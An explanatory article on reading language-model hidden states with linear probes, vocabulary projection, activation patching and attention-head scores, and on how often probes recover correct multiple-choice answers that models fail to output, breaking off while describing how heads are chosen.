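# Hidden-state probes that recover correct multiple-choice answers a language model fails to output

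## How does a language model answer a multiple-choice question, and how can its hidden states be read?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, it computes a series of vectors, called hidden states, which researchers can record. A small classifier trained on these hidden states, called a probe, sometimes picks the right option when the model outputs a wrong one. The difference between the probe's answers and the model's is called the knowledge-prediction gap. This gap matters for interpreting test scores, because a wrong letter doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacked the answer. It also raises the question of whether editing the hidden states could correct the error.

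An invented question will serve as the example:

> Question: Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?
> A. copper
> B. tin
> C. mercury
> D. zinc
> Answer:

The right output is C. Suppose that a model outputs B.

### From the prompt to a letter

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each model splits text in its own way. In one of Meta's Llama models, for example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Most tokenizers treat an A at the start of a line and an A after a space as two different tokens. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, therefore puts a space before each option label, so that the letter in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token.

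Each token then receives a starting vector of *d* numbers from a lookup table, and a stack of layers updates that vector. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Sizes vary, and the example uses those of the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has 32 layers and a *d* of 4,096.

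A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each adds its output to the vector already there:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state at one token position after layer ℓ. It equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added at that position. This running sum is called the residual stream. A layer can cancel what an earlier layer added only by adding an opposing vector.

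The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another, and as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out, the residual stream is the one channel through which it does so. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position *i* as

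Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_V · W_O, summed over all positions j ≤ i

where x(j) is the hidden state at position *j*, and W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights a(i,j) are positive and add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position *i* with a key vector from position *j*, so that positions which match well count for more. In the example, a head at the final colon might put most of its weight on the line with "mercury" and copy something from there.

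The condition j ≤ i means that the hidden state at a position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The hidden state at "tin", for example, cannot depend on "mercury", which comes a line below. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and only its final hidden state determines the next token.

To get from that state to an answer, the model normalises it (LN, a rescaling step) and multiplies it by the output matrix W_U, which holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary:

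scores = W_U · LN(h(L,T))

L is the last layer and T the last position. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The tester usually compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters and takes the letter with the highest. If the scores are 10 for A, 14 for B, 13.5 for C and 9 for D, the model's answer is B, whose half-point lead over C makes it about 1.65 times as probable. Other tokens are ignored, even if one of them, such as a line break, has a higher score than any of the letters.

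The residual stream is a sum, and multiplication by W_U is linear. If we treat the rescaling as fixed, B's lead over C is therefore the sum of contributions from each head and each feed-forward network. A few large contributions toward B can outweigh many smaller ones toward C.

### Lettered prompts and cloze scoring

A lettered prompt, like the one above, lists the options with symbols and asks for a symbol. Cloze scoring omits the list. The tester gives the model the question alone, appends each option ("copper", "tin", "mercury", "zinc") in a separate run, and computes the probability of each continuation. The most probable one counts as the model's answer. Gu and colleagues trace the method to the evaluation of GPT-3, whose developers got much better results with it.

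Cloze scoring has a difficulty with length. The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options tend to lose. An option of three tokens with probability 0.5 each comes to 0.125, and a one-token option with probability 0.2 beats it. Gu and colleagues list the usual corrections. Testers divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens or characters, or else they compare the option's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:":

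ln [ P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:") ]

This last version removes the advantage of options that are common phrases anyway. The choice of correction can change which option wins.

Under cloze scoring, the model never sees the other options, so their order cannot matter and the model does not have to produce a letter. But the method handles questions badly when they refer to the other options. "None of the above" has nothing to refer to, and neither does "which of these" in the metals question. Lettered prompts work only if the model can use the format. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cloze scoring for base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, on the grounds that they typically need worked examples in the prompt before they will produce option labels.

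The same model can have different accuracies on the same questions under the two methods. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, relate the difference to the type of task, with the lettered prompt suiting questions that require comparing options and cloze scoring suiting sentence continuation. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, conclude that the two methods measure different mixtures of knowledge and position preference. If a model gets the metals question right by cloze scoring and wrong with letters, this doesn't show that it lost the answer between its middle layers and its output, because it processed two different texts and its hidden states differed from the start.

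### What a right answer requires

A model has to get four things right to output C on the lettered prompt, and a failure at any one of them can lead to the same output, B.

1. It has to find the fact, or do the reasoning. If nothing in its weights links mercury with being liquid, or if the prompt fails to bring that link into play, tin may come out ahead because it melts at a low temperature for a metal.
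2. It has to judge the options. A model might complete the sentence "The metal that is liquid at room temperature is" with "mercury" and still rate "tin" higher when it processes the list, perhaps because "mercury" in a list of single words also fits the planet.
3. It has to link the winning option to its letter, which researchers call symbol binding. Here mercury wins, but the model attaches it to the label one line up.
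4. It has to emit that letter. The link between mercury and C may be in place and the score of C may rise, and B can still finish half a point ahead, because later layers push the other way or because the model has a letter prior, a tendency to favour B whatever the option says.

A test score counts each of these as one error. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) draw a coarser distinction in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, noting that a wrong choice can come from misunderstanding the question, the format, or both. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, also separate predicting the right phrase from mapping it to its symbol.

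The division is logical, and a network need not follow it in order. It might rate each option in turn without first retrieving "mercury", or run several of these processes in parallel in different attention heads. But the four failures should leave different traces. If the model never found the fact, reading its hidden states will recover little beyond hints from the wording of the options. If binding failed, some hidden state should favour the third option while the output favours B.

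### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, worked on image recognition, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their formula carries over to language models unchanged:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The input h is one hidden state. For a four-option question, W is a table of 4 rows and *d* columns, b is a list of four numbers, and the result p is four probabilities, one per option. Each row of W defines a direction in the space of hidden states for one option, and that option's score is high when h points in that direction. Each number in b adds a fixed amount to an option's score, regardless of the question. With a *d* of 4,096, the probe has 16,388 learned parameters.

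To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions with known answers and saves the hidden state from one layer and one token position. An optimiser then adjusts W and b, but not the model's own weights, to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Accuracy on questions left out of training is the relevant measure, because a probe with thousands of inputs and only a few hundred training questions can fit even random labels.

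A probe's labels determine what it measures. A knowledge probe learns to predict the correct option, and a prediction probe learns to predict the option the model will choose. For the metals question, both take the same h as input, but the knowledge probe's target is C and the prediction probe's target is B. If the knowledge probe outputs C, the question is a recovered error. A yes-or-no version of the probe computes σ(w·h + b) for a hidden state belonging to each option, where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the highest value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes both the joint and yes-or-no designs for language models. It favors the joint design because it found separate yes-or-no probes worse at telling one class from all the others.

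A linear probe measures how far the network has put the right answer into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. The layers only transform the prompt, so a layer's hidden states, taken together, can contain no more information about the answer, in the strict sense of information theory, than the prompt did. Alain and Bengio illustrate why the form matters with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code contains everything the picture does, but a person could not use it in time to escape. Putting the answer into a usable form is a real achievement for the network, but saying that it has done so is a weaker claim than saying that it knows the answer.

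A probe may also learn part of the task from its training labels instead of reading a result the model has already computed. Ferrando and colleagues describe one check, which is to train the same probe on randomised labels and see how well it does. Even an accurate probe that passes this test shows only a correlation between hidden states and right answers, and the model's later layers may not use the information the probe detects.

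### Vocabulary projection

The second tool needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer:

scores(ℓ) = W_U · LN(h(ℓ,T))

Applying W_U to the last layer's hidden state gives exactly the model's output. Applying it at layer 20 gives the scores the model would have produced had it skipped the remaining layers. A researcher can follow the scores of B and C from layer to layer and might see, for instance, that C leads until layer 27 and B leads from there on. This method is also called the logit lens, because a score before softmax is usually called a "logit". W_U can also be seen as a ready-made probe whose classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

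It helps to look at both scores and probabilities. If a layer adds 5 points to the scores of all four letters, their order stays the same. Probabilities show whether any letter has become more likely than the rest of the vocabulary, while the gap between two letters' scores shows which has the higher score.

The method can miss information in intermediate layers, which need not store it in the form the output matrix W_U reads. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift, in which a feature may lie in one direction at an early layer and in another at the end. The paper's remedy is to train a correction for each layer and apply it before W_U, which makes the method less simple. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat negative results from early layers as uninformative. If C does not stand out at layer 10, the model may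 not have computed it yet, or may hold it in a form that W_U does not pick up. Like a probe, the projection is only observational, so a high score for C at layer 20 does not establish that the state there influences the answer.

### Activation patching

To test for influence, one has to change something. Take two versions of the metals question, the original and a copy in which tin and mercury have swapped lines, so that B is right. Suppose that this time the model answers both correctly. The procedure that Wiegreffe and colleagues use then runs as follows:

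1. Run the swapped version and save its hidden states.
2. Run the original version, but at one layer replace the hidden state of the last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the scores of B and C with those of an undisturbed run.
4. Repeat for every layer.

The effect is the difference between f(x) and f(x | do(h = h̃)), where f is the model's output, x is the original prompt, h̃ is the saved state, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value directly. If the answer flips from C to B, the state at that layer was enough to determine the letter. A patch at the last position typically does nothing in early layers, because attention has not yet brought the relevant information there. At the final layer, the patch always flips the answer, because no later layers follow. The informative result is the layer in between at which the flip begins.

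The direction of the copy determines what the experiment tests. Copying a state from a run that shows the desired behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The two tests can give different results. If the letter depends on two heads that must both work, breaking either one is enough to lose the answer, but when both are broken, repairing only one does not restore it. If either head suffices, repairing one restores the answer and breaking one has no effect.

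Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts. In the swapped version, mercury changes both its line and its letter, so we can't tell from a flipped answer which of the two the patched state carried. Keeping the order and changing only the labels would isolate the letter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different metrics and different ways of constructing the second prompt can lead to different interpretations. Patching therefore tests causes only for particular prompts and a particular contrast.

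### Why the token position matters

All three tools require choosing a token as well as a layer. The choice of token limits what the hidden state can contain, because each position has access only to the text before it.

At the line break after "tin", the model has processed the question and two options. The hidden state there can reflect how well tin fits and how it compares with copper, but not whether a later option is better. The end of each option is the natural place to apply a yes-or-no probe, although the first option has no earlier option to be compared with.

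After "zinc", at the end of the list, a hidden state can for the first time represent which option is best overall. But the next token is only a line break or the word "Answer", so the model doesn't have to predict the letter C yet. A probe might therefore find the best option here even though a projection onto the vocabulary shows nothing about letters.

The model produces its answer letter at the colon after "Answer". The late-layer states there feed directly into the scores for A to D, so a probe on them can easily pick up the letter the model is about to output, which would be B on the metals question. If a knowledge probe at this position predicts C instead, the right option was still recoverable where the model gave the wrong one. If the probe fails here, the answer may still be recoverable from an earlier position.

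When the options are labeled A to D in order, the third option is always C, so a probe trained on such prompts could be detecting either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues separate the two by reassigning the letters while leaving the options in place. If mercury stays on the third line but is now labeled A, a probe that detects position should still predict the third line, while a probe that detects letters should switch to A.

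## How often does a trained probe pick the right option when the model picks a wrong one?

The rate depends heavily on the kind of question. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, probes pick the right option for about half or more of the questions a model gets wrong, but on school science questions they do so for fewer than one in ten. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) measured the gap between probe and model answers on eleven sets of questions and named it the knowledge-prediction gap.

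### Measuring the gap

The researchers ran their main experiments on two models trained to follow instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. They recorded the hidden state of the last prompt token after every layer, then trained a knowledge probe and a prediction probe on each layer's states. Training sets ranged from about 2,200 to 15,000 examples.

To choose among probes trained at every layer, the researchers kept only layers where the prediction probe matched the model's choice on more than 85 percent of a validation set, then took the layer with the most accurate knowledge probe. This limits the comparison to layers where the model's upcoming answer can already be predicted from the hidden state. The reported accuracies come from separate test questions. In Llama on TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe improves steadily with depth, while the prediction probe lags behind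 it in the early layers and then improves sharply. The knowledge probe becomes more accurate than the model after the middle layers.

The researchers tried to keep letter priors out of the measurement. They presented each question with its options in several orders, so that every position was correct equally often. They also tried 32 prompt formats, combining four instructions, two answer formats and four sets of symbols (capital letters in order, Roman numerals, numbers, and the letters Q, K, E and U). For each model and benchmark, they kept the format that spread the model's answers most evenly over the options. A different format might have given the model a higher score, because they selected for balance rather than accuracy.

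Besides accuracy, Park and colleagues report two measures. Agreement is the percentage of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model pick the same option. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the two assign to all the options:

KL = Σ p_model(i) · ln [ p_model(i) / p_probe(i) ], summed over the options i

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

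### Results on eleven sets of questions

The gains in this table are percentage points that the knowledge probe adds to the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Options | Qwen accuracy | Probe gain | Agreement | Llama accuracy | Probe gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 4 | 58.8 | +21.3 | 61.8 | 56.7 | +19.6 | 62.1 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 3 | 83.2 | +9.3 | 84.0 | 59.9 | +29.3 | 59.2 |
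| BBQ-Religion | 3 | 79.6 | +0.7 | 98.5 | 67.6 | +10.6 | 79.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 | 47.8 | +2.5 | 60.3 | 32.6 | +4.1 | 53.7 |
| BBH-Algorithmic (logic puzzles) | 4 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 69.6 | 45.1 | +5.5 | 62.1 |
| BBH-NLP (language puzzles) | 4 | 61.1 | +5.1 | 69.8 | 59.6 | +3.9 | 73.9 |
| MMLU Humanities (exam questions) | 4 | 59.9 | +2.6 | 78.5 | 58.6 | +3.4 | 77.9 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 4 | 78.8 | +0.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | −0.6 | 90.5 |
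| MMLU STEM | 4 | 65.2 | +0.2 | 89.7 | 54.7 | +0.2 | 91.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 3 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 85.0 | +0.2 | 98.0 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 3 | 72.3 | −0.3 | 89.8 | 75.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 |

The probe gains about 20 points on TruthfulQA with either model. On BBQ, the gain depends on the model. For questions about age, it is 29.3 points with Llama and 9.3 with Qwen, and for questions about religion it is close to zero with Qwen. The probe gains 2.5 to 5.5 points on the reasoning sets. It gains essentially nothing on the knowledge sets, apart from the humanities questions, and in two cases it does slightly worse than the model, by 0.3 and 0.6 points. The paper's statement that knowledge probes consistently outperform the models is therefore a little too strong, although losses this small don't mean much.

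The KL divergence is harder to interpret because it also depends on how confident the probe and model are, so agreement is the better guide to how often they would give different answers. For Qwen, the divergence is 0.72 on MMLU Social Sciences, where the two agree on 95.9 percent of questions, and 0.70 on BBH-Algorithmic, where they agree on only 69.6 percent. If the model is certain of C and the probe gives C a probability of one half, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69, even though both pick C.

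Park and colleagues offer two hypotheses to explain the pattern. Many BBQ questions don't contain enough information to settle them, so the correct answer is "undetermined", but the models may tend to give a definite answer anyway. On reasoning questions, models trained to write out intermediate steps may use their hidden states poorly when they have to answer immediately. The paper's text attributes some BBQ accuracies to Qwen that its table lists as Llama's results on TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age; the figures here follow the table.

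Another result in the paper suggests a simpler explanation for most of the GSM8K errors. Qwen got 91.6 percent of GSM8K questions right when it wrote free-form answers, but 47.8 percent when it chose an option directly. The probe on the last prompt token got 50.3 percent. The model could solve most of these problems by writing out an answer, but when it had to pick an option, its hidden state apparently didn't yet contain the result in a form that a linear probe could use.

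### Why the net gain is not the recovery rate

A probe that gains 2.5 points hasn't necessarily recovered only 2.5 points of errors. It may have corrected many of the model's wrong answers while getting wrong many that the model had right. To separate these, let A be the model's accuracy, P the probe's accuracy and G their agreement, all in percent of the questions. Then define

- R: the model is wrong and the probe is right (recovered errors)
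- L: the model is right and the probe is wrong
- D: both are wrong, but they pick different options

The gain is the difference between R and L, while all three kinds of case count as disagreements:

P − A = R − L

100 − G = R + L + D

Adding the two equations and solving for R gives

R = [ (P − A) + (100 − G) − D ] / 2

The published figures don't include D, so they give only a range for R. R is largest if D is zero, meaning that the probe and the model always pick the same wrong option when both are wrong. R is smallest if L is as small as the figures allow, which is usually zero.

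For Qwen 2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, the probe picks the right option on between 52 and 72 percent of the questions the model gets wrong. The model gets 41.2 percent of all questions wrong. The probe is 21.3 percentage points more accurate, and the two pick different options on 38.2 percent of questions. If the probe is right whenever the model is, it corrects the model on 21.3 percent of all questions, which gives the lower figure. If the two never pick different wrong options, the probe corrects the model on 29.75 percent of all questions, which gives the upper figure, and gets 8.45 percent wrong that the model had right.

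The same calculation gives a much wider range for GSM8K. P − A is 2.5 and 100 − G is 39.7, so R lies between 2.5 and 21.1 points. Since the model gets 52.2 percent of questions wrong, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. The probe could correct many of the model's errors and still have a small net gain if it also missed nearly as many questions that the model got right.

If we already know that the model's option is wrong, picking one of the other three at random gives the right answer a third of the time. The TruthfulQA range is well above this baseline, but the GSM8K range includes it, so the published figures don't establish that the probe beats guessing on the GSM8K questions Qwen gets wrong.

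The GSM8K probe gained 2.5 points over Qwen, so its disagreements with the model must carry some information about which option is right. A probe that switched to a random other option on 39.7 percent of questions, regardless of whether Qwen was right, and copied Qwen's answer on the rest would have gained about 7 points by correcting errors and lost about 19 by changing correct answers, for a net loss of about 12.

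Llama on BBQ-Age has the highest recovery rate in the table. The probe and Llama disagree on 40.8 percent of questions, but Llama gets only 40.1 percent wrong, so they must disagree on a few questions that Llama gets right. Allowing for this, the probe recovers between 75 and 87 percent of Llama's errors. The baseline is also higher here, because each question has three options, and choosing at random between the two that Llama rejected would recover half of its errors.

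On the knowledge sets, the probe recovers few of the model's errors, at most 15 percent for Qwen on MMLU STEM and at most 8 percent on ARC-Challenge. It mostly picks the same wrong answers as the model. We would expect this if the model never retrieved the fact, although a linear probe could also miss an answer stored in a more complicated form.

### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Park and colleagues ran the probes on three more models, using TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The last column below shows the results of applying the calculation above to their figures.

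| Questions | Model | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy | Agreement | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Mistral 7B | 40.7 | 69.5 | 46.6 | 49–69% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 76.3 | 62.1 | 45–66% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8 | 80.1 | 61.8 | 52–72% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 4B | 56.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 51–71% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen3 14B | 71.6 | 85.8 | 76.0 | 50–67% |
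| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 31.7 | 34.0 | 58.3 | 3–32% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 36.6 | 53.7 | 6–37% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8 | 50.3 | 60.3 | 5–40% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 47.1 | 46.7 | 70.4 | 0–28% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 14B | 63.5 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 0–41% |

On TruthfulQA, the gain falls from 22.2 points in Qwen3 4B to 14.2 in Qwen3 14B. The larger model also makes far fewer errors, and the range for the share of errors that the probe corrects is almost the same for both models. Judging by these two models, the gain shrinks mainly because there are fewer errors to correct. The wording of TruthfulQA's options may also help a probe find the right one, a problem discussed in the section on measurement.

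On GSM8K, the knowledge probe is less accurate than both Qwen3 models, by 0.4 points for the smaller and 6.9 for the larger. The larger model evidently uses something in its later computation that a linear probe on one hidden state doesn't capture. Its probe may correct the model on up to 14.8% of questions, while getting wrong 21.7% that the model answers correctly. Replacing all the model's answers with the probe's would therefore lower accuracy.

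### What the geometry adds

In the slides for their talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Park and colleagues report that the two probes' scores have correlations of 0.61 to 0.68 on benchmarks with large gaps and 0.97 to 0.99 on those with small gaps. They also compare the directions that the two probes learn in the space of hidden states. Ranking eight benchmarks by how misaligned these directions are gives almost the same order as ranking them by gap size, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

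They conclude that the model encodes the right answer and its own choice along different directions, and that this separation causes the gap. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear. On MMLU STEM, Qwen's choice is about the best available predictor of the right option, so a probe trained to find the right option learns to predict Qwen's choice, and the two probes' scores are correlated. On TruthfulQA, better predictors exist, and the scores diverge. The correlations may therefore mostly repeat the agreement figures. The angles are also ambiguous. In later layers the two sets of directions are nearly 90 degrees apart, but randomly chosen directions in a space this large would be about 88.7 degrees apart. Editing the hidden state is a stronger test, and the same researchers do this with a method called KAPPA, described in a later section.

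### Larger gaps on yes-or-no questions

Studies with two possible answers report gaps of 40 to 60 points. Their recovery rates must be interpreted differently, because when one of two answers is wrong, the other must be right. A rule that always reverses the model's answer would correct every error but also make every correct answer wrong. The important test is therefore whether the probe can distinguish questions the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

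In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used questions about cause and effect from the CLADDER benchmark. They focused on 80 questions that the model has to answer from a story that contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained linear probes on hidden states from questions that agree with common sense, then applied them unchanged to the contradictory ones. Across nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes scored between 96.9 and 100 percent, while the models' own Yes or No answers scored between 35 and 52.5 percent.

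Several checks support the probe results. The probes were still at least 91.9 percent accurate at two layers fixed in advance. Probes trained on random labels averaged 64 to 69 percent, well below the real probes but above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Projecting intermediate layers onto the vocabulary gave at most 58.3 percent accuracy, so the states the probes could read did not yet favour the right word.

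Most of the models scored close to 50 percent on the questions that contradict common sense. A model that followed common sense would get nearly all of these wrong, so the scores don't seem to fit Ding and Zhang's description of the models as reverting to common sense. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B answered Yes to every question. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no instruction tuning, scored 48.7 percent on the contradictory questions and 53.7 percent on those that agree with common sense. These three models' answers look largely unrelated to the story.

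The probe's task also differs from the model's. Each question came with a reversed copy asking whether the effect causes the cause, and the probe learned to tell the two directions apart, perhaps partly from the wording. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with question format, and they base their claim about what the hidden state encodes on a stricter set of questions that separates direct causes from shared causes and mere correlation. On that set, the probe for Qwen 2.5 14B and the model's own Yes or No answers were both right every time, so there is no gap between them on the questions that best control for wording.

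What the probes detect also depends on the phrasing. Ding and Zhang trained a separate probe for each of five templates, and every probe reached at least 95 percent accuracy, compared with 52.5 to 71.3 percent for the model. But a probe trained on one template averaged only 67.2 percent on the others, and accuracy was at chance for some pairs of templates.

Qwen 2.5 7B scored 26.3 percent when asked plainly whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8 percent when the prompt offered the two causal directions as options A and B. The large gap in this study comes from a Yes or No question that the models handle badly, so it is weak evidence of how often a model choosing between letters fails to output a right answer that a probe could recover.

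Ding and Zhang also tested whether the state influences the answer. In 42 questions that Qwen 2.5 7B got wrong, they replaced the last token's state at layer 27 with the state from a matching question that agrees with common sense. This corrected 57.1 percent of the answers. But layer 27 is so close to the output that the copied state may already have contained the other question's final answer. Pushing the state along the single direction they had identified changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

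### When the right answer is already in the output scores

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared the probe with both the model's scores and its final answer. They gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for a YES or NO on whether the conclusion follows. The 600 sets of premises cover 30 logical structures, each in 20 subject areas. Each set appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change of meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns.

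Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it got all 600 invalid conclusions wrong and scored 50 percent. A linear probe scored 89.8 percent. Since the probe made about 122 mistakes, it classified at least 478 of the 600 invalid conclusions correctly, or about 80 percent. Its AUROC was 0.964, which is the chance that it scores a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one, where guessing would give 0.5.

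The researchers tested each probe on a logical structure left out of its training, so it could not succeed by memorising structures. A baseline that used only word overlap reached an AUROC of 0.759. The probe still reached 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used virtually the same words as the valid ones, so it was picking up more than vocabulary.

But most of this information was also present in the model's output. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the score of NO from the score of YES at the last layer. This margin was positive on every trial, which is why the model always answered YES, but it was larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Without any training, it distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.887. The researchers then raised the cutoff from zero to a value they chose using other logical structures, which increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The probe was 39.8 points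 more accurate than the model, so the change in cutoff accounts for 31 of those points and the probe's access to hidden states for the other 8.8.

In the larger Qwen3 8B, the probe's advantage over the margin nearly disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.989 against 0.980. The model's freely generated answers were right only 84.8 percent of the time, partly because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. Choosing whichever of the two words scored higher raised accuracy to 94.3 percent. Comparing the probe with the generated text would therefore have shown a substantial gap, most of it due to how the model worded its replies.

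To test whether the cutoff mattered in more than one model, Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the scores moved further from the cutoff, with a rank correlation of −0.93. With arbitrary symbols as answers, the ranking itself was sometimes reversed, which changing the cutoff cannot fix. This second failure is more like attaching a letter to the wrong option.

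In their maze task, the model reads a series of moves on a grid and judges a proposed final position. On long paths, the probe reached an AUROC of only 0.58 and the margin 0.54, so there was little to recover. On short paths, the probe reached 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so the hidden states did contain information that the margin missed. The same method can thus distinguish a wrong cutoff, which can be corrected without access to hidden states, from a computation the model never completed.

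Park and colleagues compare their probe with the model's top choice, not with an output corrected in this way. Their balanced prompt formats should limit the problem, since a model that gave the same letter every time could not pass as balanced in their tests. Still, part of the 20-point gain on TruthfulQA could come from letter scores that are slightly too high or too low.

A newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, also has a strong default toward one answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it answered "yes" to nearly every question in a set of short reasoning problems, although probes on its hidden states reached AUROCs between 0.92 and 1.00. For questions about whether one thing is in front of or behind another, the default toward "yes" measured 1.58, while the signal from the question itself measured 0.63, which is too small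 to overturn the default even when it favors the correct answer.

High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe works on the model's errors. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) examines reasoning models that judge whether a worked solution is logically valid. A probe was about 89 percent accurate on cases that didn't fool the model, but it fell below chance on cases where the solution's valid final answer led the model to accept invalid reasoning. Adding these fooled cases to the training data raised the probe's accuracy on them only to about chance. As the model wrote out its reasoning on these cases, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8 just before the verdict, so the hidden states increasingly matched the model's wrong answer.

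## Can the right option be read from the model's own attention heads, without training a probe?

For some models and benchmarks, the right option can be read from attention heads without training a probe. A head computes a score for every earlier token to set its attention weights. In a few heads, the option whose final token scores highest is correct more often than the model's output. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found such heads in every model they examined, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. But the gains are largest where the model's letter answers are little better than guessing, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests that the model knows answers it fails to output.

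### The query-key score

The query-key score compares a head's query at the end of the prompt with its key at the end of each option:

score(i) = q(T) · k(tᵢ)

Here T is the last token of the prompt and tᵢ is the line break after option *i*. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. The line break has little meaning of its own, so its hidden state can hold a summary of the option before it. The full stop just before the line break works about as well. Averaging the score over all of an option's tokens works poorly, and the option's letter is almost useless unless the prompt contains worked examples.

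Suppose that, on the metals question, a head's query at the final colon is (3, −1) and its keys at the four line breaks are those in the table. Real queries and keys are much longer, with 128 numbers each in LLaMA 2 7B.

| Option | Key | Query-key score | Rotation | Score after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. copper | (1, 0) | 3 | 70° | 2.0 |
| B. tin | (2, 1) | 5 | 50° | 7.0 |
| C. mercury | (2, −1) | 7 | 30° | 5.6 |
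| D. zinc | (1, 2) | 1 | 10° | 2.2 |

Mercury's score is 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7, the highest of the four, so the head's answer is C.

The last two columns show why the researchers take the score before position encoding. A LLaMA model rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so a key's final score also depends on its distance from the query. With the table's invented angles, tin overtakes mercury only because of its position in the list. Leaving out the rotation removes this effect, but the model uses the rotated scores, so the query-key score doesn't determine what the head reads. Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested the actual attention weights. In LLaMA 2 7B, without worked examples, the weights did about as well as the query-key score on three of four benchmarks and 5.7 points worse on the fourth.

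The researchers call these components select-and-copy heads. The match between query and key selects an option, and the head then copies information from that option's line break to the last position. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes similar "decision heads" in four model families. These heads also attend mainly to the text of the options, while correct-letter heads (see the section on symbol binding) attend to the letters. Attention to the symbols seems to matter too. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that models answering questions about images were more accurate with the sets of option symbols that certain copying heads attended to more decisively.

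### Choosing a head

LLaMA 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and most of them are not involved in picking options. In their main experiments, Tulchinskii and colleagues measured every head's accuracy on 5 percent of the labelled questions, typically 500, and tested the best head on the remaining 95 percent. They repeated this selection for each benchmark and each number of worked examples.

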